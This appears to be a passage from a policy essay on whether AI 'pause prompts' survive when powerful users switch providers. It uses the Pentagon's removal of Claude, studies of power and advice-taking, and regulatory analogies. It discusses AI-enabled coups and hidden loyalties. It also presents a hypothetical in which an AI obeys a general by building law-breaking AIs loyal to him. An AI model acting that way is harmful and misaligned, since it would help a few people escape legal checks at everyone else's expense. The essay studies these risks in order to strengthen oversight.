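Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on its classified systems, more than a month after signing agreements for those systems. The agreements allowed it to use the models but didn't show that they could do the work.

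The 90 per cent figure comes from the Pentagon's technology chief, as reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). As with partial switching, volume can be a misleading measure, because if the remaining tenth included intelligence for air strikes, some of the most serious decisions still depended on Claude.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, one day after the ban. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in operations against Iran, as well as for research, analysis and intelligence gathering, in the last days before the Pentagon announced in October that it had stopped. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, the BBC story as reprinted by MyJoyOnline, relies largely on anonymous sources, including former defence officials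 and contractors. The Pentagon made its announcement only after the BBC had asked about these claims.

The Pentagon may not have stopped using Claude completely. The announcement on 5 October was that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", with no exceptions. But when a CNBC interviewer asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he replied that it was not doing so for war or supply chain activities, "not for those things that they refuse to do", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer leaves open other uses, though he named none and may only have been speaking loosely.

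Michael also described Anthropic's limits more broadly than the court record does. He complained that its terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, which he said made it useless to an organisation whose suppliers develop weapons. The California court found that Anthropic had agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on autonomous lethal warfare and mass surveillance. Michael may have had other terms in mind, but his remarks don't match the offer that the Pentagon turned down.

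### Why parts of the government stayed

Much of the delay came from how the Pentagon used Claude. The model ran inside Maven Smart System, a platform operated by Palantir that organises satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. Maven fed data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets, and officials often used the technology to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors. Removing Claude therefore meant changing a system that analysts depended on during a war.

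Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the BBC that the delay showed "these things are not just plug and play". In the cost model, the delay is a large *S*. A former senior defence official also recalled concern inside the department about moving from Anthropic to OpenAI and other tools, which is a concern about *G*.

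Seven months is still a poor estimate of how long the technical work takes. The BBC could not establish why the Pentagon missed its deadline. The war gave officials a reason not to disturb working systems, and some may have hoped that a settlement or a court ruling would make the change unnecessary. Ten days after winning in the D.C. Circuit, the Pentagon announced that it had finished. A principal in a hurry, with no war under way, might have switched sooner, and one without a direct order from the president might never have finished.

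The government had a further reason to stay in contact with Anthropic because the company's Mythos models are unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic announced in April that it would release Mythos to selected organisations for defensive work. According to news reports cited by the California court, the White House budget office began preparing rules so that agencies could use it, and NASA and the National Security Agency began deploying it. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, so part of the department was adopting a new Anthropic model within weeks of the order to remove all of the company's models.

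Michael defended the distinction in May, telling CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and repair vulnerabilities. One of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon employees had used Mythos throughout the controversy. The department could accept a rival's model for ordinary analysis, but in cybersecurity an adversary might exploit a weakness that a second-best model had missed. *G* was much larger there, so officials were willing to deal with a supplier they had called a threat.

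The government was also divided. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban in September despite comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Outside the Pentagon, much of the exit had already been reversed. After Lin's ruling in March, the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, restored Anthropic to its AI platform and its list of approved suppliers. Trump met Amodei twice at the White House in the week before the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Claude.

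Different parts of the government acted separately. The Pentagon left slowly and perhaps incompletely, many civilian agencies left in days and could return within weeks, and some security officials adopted a stronger Anthropic model while their colleagues removed older ones. Under the rulings, even a defence contractor could use Claude for its other work. Much of this resembles partial switching on the scale of a state.

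### Consumers who moved the other way

Some members of the public began using Claude as the Pentagon was moving away from it. Harris and Cho report that Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store on 28 February, the day after the ban. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon reportedly led some people to uninstall ChatGPT. Given the timing, the dispute probably caused at least part of this shift, and Harris and Cho conclude that the government's actions appear to have contributed.

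A chart position measures Claude's popularity against other apps over a short period. It doesn't show how many people used Claude or how many were still using it a month later. Many of the newcomers may also have kept ChatGPT, since people often use more than one assistant. The uninstalls are better evidence that people left ChatGPT, but without a count nobody can tell whether they made a noticeable difference to OpenAI.

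The two restrictions applied to surveillance and weapons, which hardly any of these consumers would have wanted Claude's help with, so they weren't choosing more friction for themselves. They may have admired Anthropic's stand, distrusted the Pentagon, or heard of Claude for the first time. Their behaviour shows that a developer can attract customers by refusing a powerful one, but not that those customers would welcome an assistant that asks whether they should sleep on a decision. Gaining consumers also doesn't restore the coverage lost when a military command leaves.

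Anthropic lost little revenue with the Pentagon agreement, which was worth at most $100 million a year. That was less than 1 per cent of the company's annual revenue, projected from its current sales at $14 billion in mid-February. By May the projection had passed $47 billion. Harris and Cho don't say how much of that growth came from the publicity, but new models probably account for much more of it.

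The designations threatened to cost Anthropic much more than the lost contract. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in business because Hegseth had told every military contractor to stop dealing with it. Another developer would have to consider that penalty, as well as the lost customer, when deciding whether to keep a restriction or pause prompt that an important government dislikes. Lin's August ruling lifted the general ban on dealing with Anthropic, but contractors still can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

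## Whether the most powerful leave most easily

Premise 4 of the objection is that the most powerful principals can most easily get an assistant that doesn't urge them to pause. The Pentagon's slow exit from Claude is one reason to doubt this, but it is only one case. Nobody seems to have measured whether powerful people are more likely to abandon an assistant over pause prompts. The nearest experiments test how people who feel powerful treat factual advice from other people, so both sides rely on argument for much of their case.

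### What a few departures do to coverage

Stake-weighted coverage weights each principal by how much their decisions affect others. Suppose 1,000 principals use an assistant that issues pause prompts. Of these, 990 are ordinary users with a weight of 1 each, and ten are heads of governments or very large companies with a weight of 500 each. The total weight is 990 + 5,000 = 5,990.

Now suppose that 50 ordinary users, about 5 per cent of them, and eight of the ten leaders leave for a compliant assistant. The remaining 942 principals, or 94 per cent, still receive pause prompts. But their combined weight is only 940 + 1,000 = 1,940, so the prompts cover about 32 per cent of the stakes.

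| Who leaves | Principals who still get prompts | Stakes covered |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ordinary users | 95% | 99% |
| 500 ordinary users | 50% | 92% |
| 50 ordinary users and eight leaders | 94% | 32% |
| 50 ordinary users, while eight leaders take half their weighty decisions elsewhere | 95%, some only half the time | 66% |

The weights are invented, and people could disagree about how much more a president's decisions matter than a shopkeeper's. The exact weight matters less once it is large, so the main concern is the share of leaders who leave. With a weight of 50 for each leader, coverage in the third case would be 70 per cent. With a weight of 5,000 it would be 21 per cent, and it can't fall below 20 per cent at any weight, because two of the ten leaders have stayed.

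The measure treats all of a principal's weighty decisions alike, so it is flawed when a leader switches assistants for only some of them. Suppose a head of government has nine decisions with stakes of 10 each and one, whether to go to war, with stakes of 410. If she takes only the war decision to another assistant, 90 per cent of her weighty decisions remain exposed to pause prompts, but those decisions carry only 18 per cent of the total stakes. Weighting each decision by its own stakes would correct this, but someone would then have to judge the stakes of every decision.

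### What power makes easier

A large organisation can spread the work of switching assistants over many decisions, but a single leader makes few important ones. Replacing an assistant for a minister alone could take hundreds of hours of staff time for each important decision the minister makes.

The minister might order the switch anyway, because other people would do the work. In the cost model, principals bear the switching cost themselves. But a leader who tells staff to replace an assistant spends a few minutes giving the order, while the staff spend months on contracts, software and testing. Switching can therefore be easy for the leader even when it is expensive for the organisation. This is probably the best argument for premise 4, and it applies to a chief executive as much as to a president.

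Powerful principals can also check that a change has worked. MacAskill and Davidson point out that people in charge of AI systems could shape the systems' priorities with instructions and fine-tuning, then test their behavior extensively. A ministry can try a model on a thousand mock decisions before using it for a real one, while an ordinary user who tells an assistant never to suggest waiting learns whether the instruction worked only when the next big decision comes up.

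Governments and very large customers can pressure a supplier to change its assistant and punish it for refusing, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. MacAskill and Davidson expect more of this, writing that once AI is capable enough, "those with power will make demands about how it behaves". They think the process will be haphazard unless someone works out acceptable terms in advance, and that some companies may be needlessly sidelined or taken over. A developer that expects such demands might leave pause prompts out of its government products before any official complains.

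### Leaders and owners of AI companies

The people who run AI companies can avoid pause prompts most easily, because they don't have to leave their own product. Their company trains the model, so it can keep an internal version without the public version's pause prompts. That internal version may also be newer and stronger than anything a customer can buy. In the cost model, *S* is then close to zero and *G* is negative.

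This is awkward for the proposal because the people in Forethought's two main test cases both work at AI companies. One is a chief executive facing a worrying safety finding, and the other is an executive dividing up computing power. MacAskill and Davidson use the second kind of decision in the case against their own view. The argument is that an AI's advice might slightly shift the split between safety research and work on more capable models, but leaders' priorities and market forces would matter far more. If so, keeping the prompts switched on would make little difference.

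Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups* that senior officials in AI projects or governments could gain exclusive use of superhuman abilities in strategic planning, persuasion, weapons development and cyber offence, then build up their power until they were able to stage a coup. The paper's summary lists leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely to try. This is a forecast, since it concerns systems that surpass top human experts in these fields. Such access would be far more serious than a private version without pause prompts, but whoever controls access to a model can arrange either.

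An owner can also order changes to the public model. In the example with 1,000 principals, removing the prompts from that model would end them for everyone at once, including the people who valued them. Employees would have to make the change, and some might object or tell the press, but otherwise few people would notice.

### Experiments on power and advice

Being able to leave easily doesn't make a leader want to. Two sets of experiments suggest that feeling powerful makes people less willing to use advice, which bears on how a leader would receive a pause prompt. Both use the same measure:

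weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (adviser's answer − first answer)

If someone guesses that a jar holds $20 in coins, then changes the guess to $22 after an adviser says $30, they have given the advice a weight of 0.2. A weight of 0 means ignoring the adviser, and a weight of 1 means adopting the adviser's answer.

In *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, See, Morrison and colleagues (2011) first asked 208 people who were about to start a business degree, most of them still in full-time jobs, to rate their own power at work. An average of four colleagues then rated how much each person took others' opinions into account. People who reported more power got slightly lower ratings, but the simple correlation was weak (−0.09), and the relationship was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for gender, length of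 acquaintance and how good a leader the colleagues thought the person was.

In a second study, 63 students estimated the tuition fees of seven universities and then saw another student's answers. Those who thought of themselves as powerful moved their estimates less towards the other student's answers, even though these were always right to the nearest hundred dollars.

See and colleagues then assigned power at random. Before revising their estimates, participants wrote briefly about a time when they had power over someone or a time when they lacked it. Those who recalled having power were more confident in their first answers, though those answers were no more accurate, and they gave the advice less weight. The last study used real advice of varying quality. The high-power group's final estimates were off by $10,015 on average, compared with $8,748 for the low-power group. In the abstract,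 See and colleagues present this as evidence that power makes people less accurate, but the p-value was 0.086, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

Tost, Gino and Larrick's *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking* (2012) used a similar writing exercise in four experiments and found much larger effects. In the first, 107 students estimated people's weight from photographs. The high-power group completely ignored the advice on 65.6 per cent of their judgements, compared with 34.2 per cent for a control group who had written about a trip to the supermarket.

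| Experiment | Weight on advice, high power | Weight on advice, low power |
|---|---|---|
| See and colleagues, 254 adults (some in a control group), coin jars | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| See and colleagues, 126 students, tuition fees | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Tost and colleagues, 132 students, coin jars | 0.14 | 0.63 |

In the third experiment, with 199 participants, the high-power group ignored advisers from the top 5 per cent of performers about as often as average ones (56.0 and 53.3 per cent of the time). The low-power group ignored the top performers only 6.7 per cent of the time. High-power participants also reported feeling more competitive when their adviser was an expert, and Tost and colleagues suggest that these participants took expert advice as a challenge to their standing.

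The fourth experiment is the most useful for anyone designing a pause prompt. All 202 participants recalled having power, and the researchers told some that they would later cooperate with their adviser and others that they would compete. Participants who expected to compete ignored an expert's advice on 38.7 per cent of judgements, compared with 15.1 per cent for those who expected to cooperate. A leader might similarly accept a suggestion to wait from an assistant that is visibly helping with her project, but reject it from one that seems to be judging her work.

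### How far to trust these results

The smaller effect is the safer guide, because writing a few sentences seems unlikely to reduce the weight people give to advice from 0.63 to 0.14. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets from 17,296 people. They found that people moved 37 per cent of the way towards an adviser of unstated quality and 48 per cent towards one who seemed good. In the two experiments where See and colleagues assigned power at random, participants were below both figures whether or not they felt powerful, while the low-power group in Tost and colleagues' coin experiment was well above them.

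Another reason for caution about the larger study is that Harvard revoked the tenure of its second author, Francesca Gino, in May 2025 after allegations of academic misconduct, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). Gino denies committing misconduct, as Byrne reports in *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence* (2025). The Many Co-Authors project, which asked Gino's collaborators where their data came from, lists her as involved in collecting the data for all four experiments. The project covers every paper she co-wrote and posts the collaborators' answers without vetting them, so a paper's inclusion is not an accusation against it.

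There seems to be no direct replication of either set of experiments, and the method they share has had mixed results elsewhere. Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, used large samples to repeat work in which feelings of power had improved people's golf, and concluded that power may have little or no effect on motor performance. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017), in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, argue that the effect of the recall exercise depends on how easily people can remember the event. See and colleagues' workplace survey didn't use the exercise, so it avoids this problem, but it found the weakest association.

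Even if the effect is real, students who have just recalled being in charge of something are poor stand-ins for heads of state. The advice also came from people rather than AI assistants, and it was about facts, such as the contents of a jar. See and colleagues note an argument for the opposite result, that powerful people pay more attention to whatever serves their goals and so might make better use of helpful advice. On that argument, a leader would be more willing to wait after hearing that a key supplier is about to fail than after hearing that the decision is important.

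The experiments also measured whether people ignored an adviser, and nobody in them could choose a different one. Ignoring advice and leaving the adviser are partly substitutes. A leader who easily dismisses a pause prompt has little reason to switch assistants to avoid it, so power may lead people to dismiss more prompts but switch less often. Competitive feelings make switching more likely, because a leader who resents being questioned may want a new assistant even if the questions take no time.

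### What holds powerful principals back

Leaders often have rivals, so switching to a weaker open-weight model is a poor way for them to avoid pause prompts. MacAskill and Davidson imagine a country whose government sees being six months behind another country's AI as a threat to its existence. Few governments in that position would fall months behind to avoid an occasional question, though with a special version of the best model they could avoid the question without falling behind.

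Large institutions also build assistants into systems that are hard to change, which is much of the reason the Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude. This restricts individual leaders less. Unless security rules forbid it, a defence minister can ask another assistant a single important question on a phone while the ministry keeps using the original.

Leaders rarely act alone, however. According to the summary of *AI-enabled coups*, even dictators rely on others to stay in power, since they need personnel to use armed force and civil servants to govern. If a chief executive decides on a merger with a compliant assistant, lawyers, bankers and finance staff still have to carry it out, and their own assistants may urge them to pause while they draft the papers. Suppose each of five people on the deal has a 10 per cent chance of being urged to pause and then raising the concern with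 the chief executive. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one person raises it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

Staff may also want the pause for their own reasons. A general counsel who will have to defend the merger in court, or a board member who is liable for it, might be glad that the assistant raised the question. In See and colleagues' survey, the people whom coworkers rated as most open to advice were also rated as good leaders, although being liked could have raised both ratings. This protection may not last. Davidson and colleagues worry that advanced AI could take over the work for which leaders now need other people. A leader whose whole staff is one compliant AI would have nobody to pass on a concern.

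Visibility discourages the slowest and most expensive exits, such as a government changing supplier. The government usually has to sign contracts and tell its staff, and journalists or legislators may ask why it wanted a more obedient assistant. Those questions could embarrass a leader who values a reputation for careful judgement. Quick exits are harder to see, so visibility would not discourage a leader from changing a setting, asking a rival assistant a single question or using an internal version at an AI company.

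Powerful people's mistakes do more harm, but the higher stakes make them value a pause more only to the extent that they share the loss and notice the risk in time. Stake-weighted coverage includes the effect on others, while a principal choosing an assistant considers mainly the effect on themselves. A chief executive who overpays for a company by $5 billion would have done well to spend a day checking, but may lose a job and a bonus while shareholders lose the $5 billion. A head of government who starts a foolish war may suffer less from it than almost anyone else.

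These points support premise 4 for exits that keep the same model, such as a special version, settings changed by an aide, or an executive's internal copy. Power helps much less with replacing an institution's main supplier, and may even make it harder, because powerful institutions have more to replace.

### Hurried, overconfident and decided principals

How much the departures matter also depends on why a leader doesn't want to pause. Even if everyone had to use the same assistant, a pause prompt would work on some leaders and fail on others.

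A hurried principal doesn't object to waiting but hasn't noticed that there is time, or hasn't thought of a way to use it. A minister about to approve an evacuation plan at midnight might gladly accept a suggestion to ring the regional commander first. The prompt helps most here if it proposes a short pause with a definite purpose, because that lowers *f* and raises *b*. MacAskill and Davidson recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who received an alert of an American nuclear launch in 1983. Protocol required him to report it, but he correctly judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on. An assistant would have had time only to ask what else would confirm the alert. Hurried principals have little reason to switch assistants, because a good prompt helps them and a bad one takes seconds to dismiss.

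An overconfident principal has time to pause but sees no point in it. The experiments on power describe this person best, and they suggest ways to make a prompt to pause more likely to work. See and colleagues note that people discount advice particularly once they have formed a judgement, so an assistant might do better to suggest a check when the leader first describes the problem than after she has announced the answer. They also suggest that people in senior roles may feel they are supposed to look sure of themselves. In a private conversation with an assistant, the leader can change her mind without anyone else knowing. Even so, most prompts to such a person would probably fail, and some would make her look for another assistant.

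A principal who has decided and wants no check will dismiss a prompt to pause, whether or not they can switch to another assistant. Sometimes that is harmless, because the person has already done the thinking. Churchill rejected strong arguments for negotiating with Hitler after the fall of France, and an adviser who kept urging him to consult more widely might have helped the wrong side. In other cases, the principal avoids checks because the plan wouldn't survive them.

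As a rough illustration, suppose four of the ten leaders in the earlier example are hurried, three are overconfident and three have decided. Suppose also that pause prompts would improve 10 per cent of the hurried leaders' weighty decisions, 2 per cent of the overconfident leaders' and none of the others'. If all the overconfident and decided leaders left, the prompts would cover only 40 per cent of the ten leaders' decisions but keep 87 per cent of their benefit. If the hurried leaders left instead, the prompts would still cover 60 per cent of the decisions but lose 87 per cent of their benefit. These percentages are guesses, but if the people most eager to escape pause prompts are also the ones the prompts help least, stake-weighted coverage exaggerates the harm done when they leave.

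A pause prompt may even help a determined plotter. An assistant that asks a general whether he has thought about how the courts or the navy will respond helps him plan a better coup. MacAskill and Davidson describe two versions of a case in which a general tells an AI to make a new regiment loyal to him alone and capable of breaking the law. Urging him to pause would achieve nothing in either. In one, the AI obeys the law itself but has no rule against building other AIs that don't, so it does as he asks. In the other, it refuses and reports him.

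Refusals have worked when the person giving the orders couldn't quickly find someone else who would obey. In 1991 the organisers of a coup in Moscow ordered the Alpha Group, a special forces unit, to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering. The commanders refused and the coup collapsed. An AI's refusal would have less effect if a general could switch to a compliant model within minutes. The option to switch therefore threatens refusals as well as advice to pause, and more is at stake with refusals.

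Checks outside the assistant don't depend on which model the plotter prefers. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several stakeholders, so that no small group has sole use of them. They also want governments to oversee these projects more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers. Buying from several providers protects a government against hidden loyalties in any one supplier's model, but it also lets a minister who dislikes being asked to wait switch to another approved assistant.

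## Rules that bind every provider or follow the principal

Switching assistants does little for a principal if the next one has to interrupt them in the same way. The law can require every provider to impose the same pause, or it can attach a record or restriction to the principal that each new provider must respect.

In the cost model, a uniform rule makes asking elsewhere less attractive. The second assistant issues the prompt too, so taking a question to it costs *s + d*, always more than the *d* of dismissing the first prompt. If the rule imposes a wait that nobody can dismiss, going elsewhere costs *s* plus the same wait. This holds only for assistants the rule covers, and asking any other assistant still costs just *s*.

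### Break reminders for companion chatbots

No government appears to require AI assistants to suggest that users pause before major decisions. The closest laws cover companion chatbots, which maintain a personal relationship with the user, and those laws mostly address long or emotional use.

New York's law, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), protects users of any age. A provider must tell users at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours while it continues, that they are not communicating with a human. The provider doesn't have to suggest a break. The law applies only to systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes tools designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, and tools that a business uses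 internally.

California went further for children. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a provider that knows a user is a minor to remind them, by default, every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. The law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or internal research, so a general assistant that people also use for companionship might be covered by California's law but not New York's.

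In September 2026 California replaced providers' duties towards known minors with Adam's Law (text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). From July 2027, providers must give children "usage reminders", though the law doesn't say how often, and must limit children's use by default to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these limits. A provider that doesn't determine users' ages must apply the protections to everyone. The old reminder requirement appears to lapse on 1 January 2027, so California may not require break reminders for six months.

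China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026. The measures, translated into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), apply to services for the public that provide continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character and way of communicating. They do not cover work assistants or services that answer factual questions, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary. Providers must display a reminder after every two consecutive hours of use. Latham & Watkins list this among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence, but Just Security, an online law and policy journal, describes it as applying to users of all ages.

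| Rule | Whom it protects | Time-based duty | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Users of any age | Notice every three hours that the chatbot isn't human | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | Known minors | Suggestion of a break every three hours | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher |
| California, Adam's Law | Under-18s, or everyone if the provider doesn't determine ages | Usage reminders and default time limits | Up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one |
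| China, 2026 | Users of emotional companion services | Reminder every two hours | Fines of up to about $30,000; suspension of the service |

The Chinese fines are trivial for a large company, but suspension isn't. App stores must also check that a companion service has completed its safety assessment before listing it, so the authorities don't have to find every provider themselves.

Some rules depend on what a user writes as well as how long they have been writing. In China, a provider that detects a threat to life or a major loss of property must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The property provision comes closest to covering weighty decisions, but it applies to emergencies in a user's private life and requires much more than advice to wait.

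A California bill would have required a pause after a user credibly expressed a crisis twice within 72 hours, along with a referral to a suicide helpline (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, *AB 1988*, 2026). The bill reached the state Senate in May (CalMatters, *AB 1988*, 2026), but it doesn't seem to have become law. Its trigger was a risk of suicide, which is easier to define than an unwise merger and is a stronger reason to interrupt.

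A New York law could also make it harder for chatbots to urge minors to pause. From 1 January 2027, it prohibits chatbots from flattering minors, which should make assistants less sycophantic. But Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) reports that it also prohibits them from presenting opinions as their own, or raising a minor's emotions more than the request requires. An assistant that told a 17-year-old "I think you should sleep on this before leaving school" might break that rule. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit group, told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined (carried by Boston 25 News as *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

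No one seems to have published figures on how well providers comply with the reminder duties, or on how many users have moved to chatbots that ignore them. California's annual reports, which begin in July 2027, will cover crisis referrals and suicide protocols, not break reminders. Adam's Law requires audits only from 2029, and companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt from them until 2032. These smaller providers must still observe the time limits, but they have less reason to worry about being checked. The bill's June version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), would have required annual audits, but industry groups objected to the burden on companies, especially start-ups.

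Teenagers could also get around the two-hour daily limit in Adam's Law by switching between providers that comply. The limit counts only time spent with chatbots "under the operator's control", so a teenager with accounts at three companies could use chatbots for six hours a day without any company breaking the law. Preventing this would require the companies to share a record of each child's use, which would create privacy risks.

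### GAMSTOP, a restriction that follows the person

Britain already has a shared record of this kind for gambling. GAMSTOP is a free register of people who have barred themselves from gambling online. It began in 2018, and since March 2020 the Gambling Commission has required every online operator it licenses to take part.

A person registers with GAMSTOP once, giving details such as their name, date of birth, address and email, and chooses an exclusion period of between six months and five years. When someone tries to open an account or log in, the operator checks their details against the register and turns them away if there is a match. A registered person can't cancel the exclusion during that period. Afterwards it continues until they ask GAMSTOP to lift it and wait 24 hours.

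The register prevents people who have barred themselves from betting from getting around the bar by moving to another licensed site, which they could otherwise do in minutes. The Commission can suspend the licence of an operator that doesn't connect to the register, as it did with two companies when the requirement began.

When the consultancy Sonnet evaluated the scheme in 2021, around four in five of the users it surveyed said they had stopped gambling or cut down. But people tend to register when their gambling is at its worst, so some would have cut down anyway. Those who had gone back to gambling may also have been less willing to answer a survey from the scheme they had evaded.

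There are two main ways around GAMSTOP. Early on, a BBC investigation found that people could get past the checks by changing some of their details. The more lasting problem is unlicensed sites. Marketing pages target people who have registered with GAMSTOP by promoting these sites as "not on GAMSTOP". In research on illegal gambling published in 2025, the Gambling Commission identified people who had excluded themselves as one of the groups using these sites. Their number is hard to estimate because illegal operators don't report their customers.

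The register is still useful despite this leakage. A person who feels an urge to gamble at midnight may not look for an unlicensed site, or may not trust one with a bank card. The scheme helps someone whose resolve weakens for an hour much more than someone who is determined to gamble.

An AI version might let a chief executive register in advance for a one-day wait before any acquisition, and every licensed assistant would have to observe it. This would suit leaders who know they are overconfident, but those who want no check wouldn't sign up.

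Such a register would also be harder to run than one for gambling. A gambling site only has to recognise the person, since everything it offers is gambling. An AI assistant would have to recognise both the person and the decision, and the chief executive could avoid recognition by describing the acquisition as a hypothetical case or having a deputy ask. The assistants would need to identify every user, and the register would contain sensitive information about the decisions its members didn't trust themselves to make.

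### Auditor changes, a record that follows the company

Companies have an incentive to look for an auditor who will approve their accounts, a practice known as opinion shopping. US securities rules let a listed company change auditors, but Item 304 of Regulation S-K requires it to explain the change publicly.

Suppose an auditor believes that a company has recorded $40 million of sales too early, and the company dismisses it.

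1. Within four business days, the company must report the dismissal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), stating whether its board or audit committee approved the decision.
2. It must describe any disagreement over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit in the last two financial years or since, if the matter was serious enough that the auditor would have mentioned it in its report had it not been resolved. There need not have been an argument, since a difference of opinion is enough.
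3. It must show this account to the old auditor and ask for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees. The letter becomes public.
4. It must disclose certain earlier consultations with the new auditor. These include asking about the disputed sales, or receiving advice about the likely audit opinion that was important to the company's decision on an accounting matter.

The SEC added the rule on consultations in 1988 because it was worried about opinion shopping. The scheme doesn't rely only on the company's account, because the old auditor could publicly contradict the company in its letter if the company left out the $40 million.

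Researchers have still found signs that companies successfully shop for favourable audit opinions, though comparing opinions before and after a change of auditor can miss this. Chow and Rice (1982), in *Qualified Audit Opinions and Auditor Switching*, found that US companies with unfavourable opinions changed auditors more often, but were no more likely to get a clean opinion the next year than similar companies that stayed. However, the companies that switched might have received even worse opinions if they had stayed.

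Lennox (2000) dealt with this problem in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* by estimating what opinion each company would have received if it had made the opposite choice about whether to switch auditors. He concluded that British companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite choice. On this account, a company can also shop for opinions by keeping an auditor it knows to be lenient.

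British companies aren't subject to Item 304, but *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* (Newton, Persellin and colleagues, 2016) applied a similar method in the United States. It found evidence that companies successfully shopped for clean opinions on their financial controls, particularly where more auditors competed for the work. Both studies rely on statistical estimates of opinions that no auditor gave. They suggest that disclosure doesn't eliminate opinion shopping, but they can't show how much more of it there would be without disclosure.

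In *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2016) found that some companies in China got a better opinion by changing the partner in charge while keeping the same audit firm. Item 304 applies to changes of firm, so it would not cover a change of partner. Similarly, a disclosure rule for changes of AI supplier would not cover a principal who negotiated a special version from the same developer.

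A comparable rule for AI might require a listed company to report that it had replaced an assistant after rejecting its advice to wait on a major transaction. Investors could then ask why. But the rule would have weaknesses that Item 304 doesn't. Listed companies must have an auditor, but a chief executive can do without an AI adviser. Partial switching wouldn't trigger a report, because the company would keep its original supplier. The developer often couldn't confirm the company's account, since it may never see the conversations, as the Californian court found in the case of Anthropic and the Pentagon.

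A private record might be more practical. The company could log the pauses that any of its assistants recommended on large transactions, and show the log to the board. Directors would then learn if a chief executive ignored every suggestion to consult them. But executives could become wary of asking an assistant anything, or switch to a private account that the company doesn't record.

### What people did after age-verification laws

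The best measurements of users leaving providers that obey a rule come from studies of online pornography laws. Many US states require pornography sites to check that visitors are adults. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang and colleagues, 2025) used Google search data to compare states that had adopted these laws with weighted combinations of states that hadn't.

Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51 per cent. Searches for the largest site that didn't comply rose by 48.1 per cent, and searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, rose by 23.6 per cent. These percentages have different starting points, so subtracting one from another doesn't show how many people stopped looking. The search data also doesn't measure visits or distinguish a 15-year-old from an adult who didn't want to show identification.

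Pornhub, the largest compliant site, blocked visitors from many of these states instead of checking their ages, so some people switched because they had no choice. A pause prompt that takes half a minute to dismiss should displace far fewer people. A mandatory wait is a closer comparison, especially if users have to identify themselves so that the next assistant they try can enforce it.

A single search turned up free, familiar alternatives that ignored the law, and the states had little power over them. China's rules on companion services could have the same weakness. Latham & Watkins thinks they probably don't apply to providers abroad. A law requiring pauses would keep more people from switching assistants if it also applied to app stores and the companies that host models.

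### Whom a rule would reach

A uniform rule would work best on people who get their assistants from an app store and on firms that buy them from established suppliers. A bank, for example, won't risk its licence to spare its staff an occasional prompt to pause. Developers would also no longer have to fear that a rival would attract customers by dropping the prompts.

A rule that binds every provider would do much less about people who run open-weight models privately, though they may have to accept a model some months behind the best. There may be nobody to impose the duty on. New York's law, for example, binds whoever provides an AI companion to a "user", and defines a user as someone who isn't the operator, so a person who runs a model on their own computer for their own use appears to fall outside it. A legislature could rewrite the definition, but it would still have to find out what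 people do on their own machines.

Governments would be the largest exception. They wouldn't always need to exempt themselves openly, because exclusions written for ordinary employers can cover them too. Adam's Law doesn't apply to an entity that offers a chatbot only to its own personnel for work, and China's measures cover services for the public, so neither would apply to a ministry's internal assistant.

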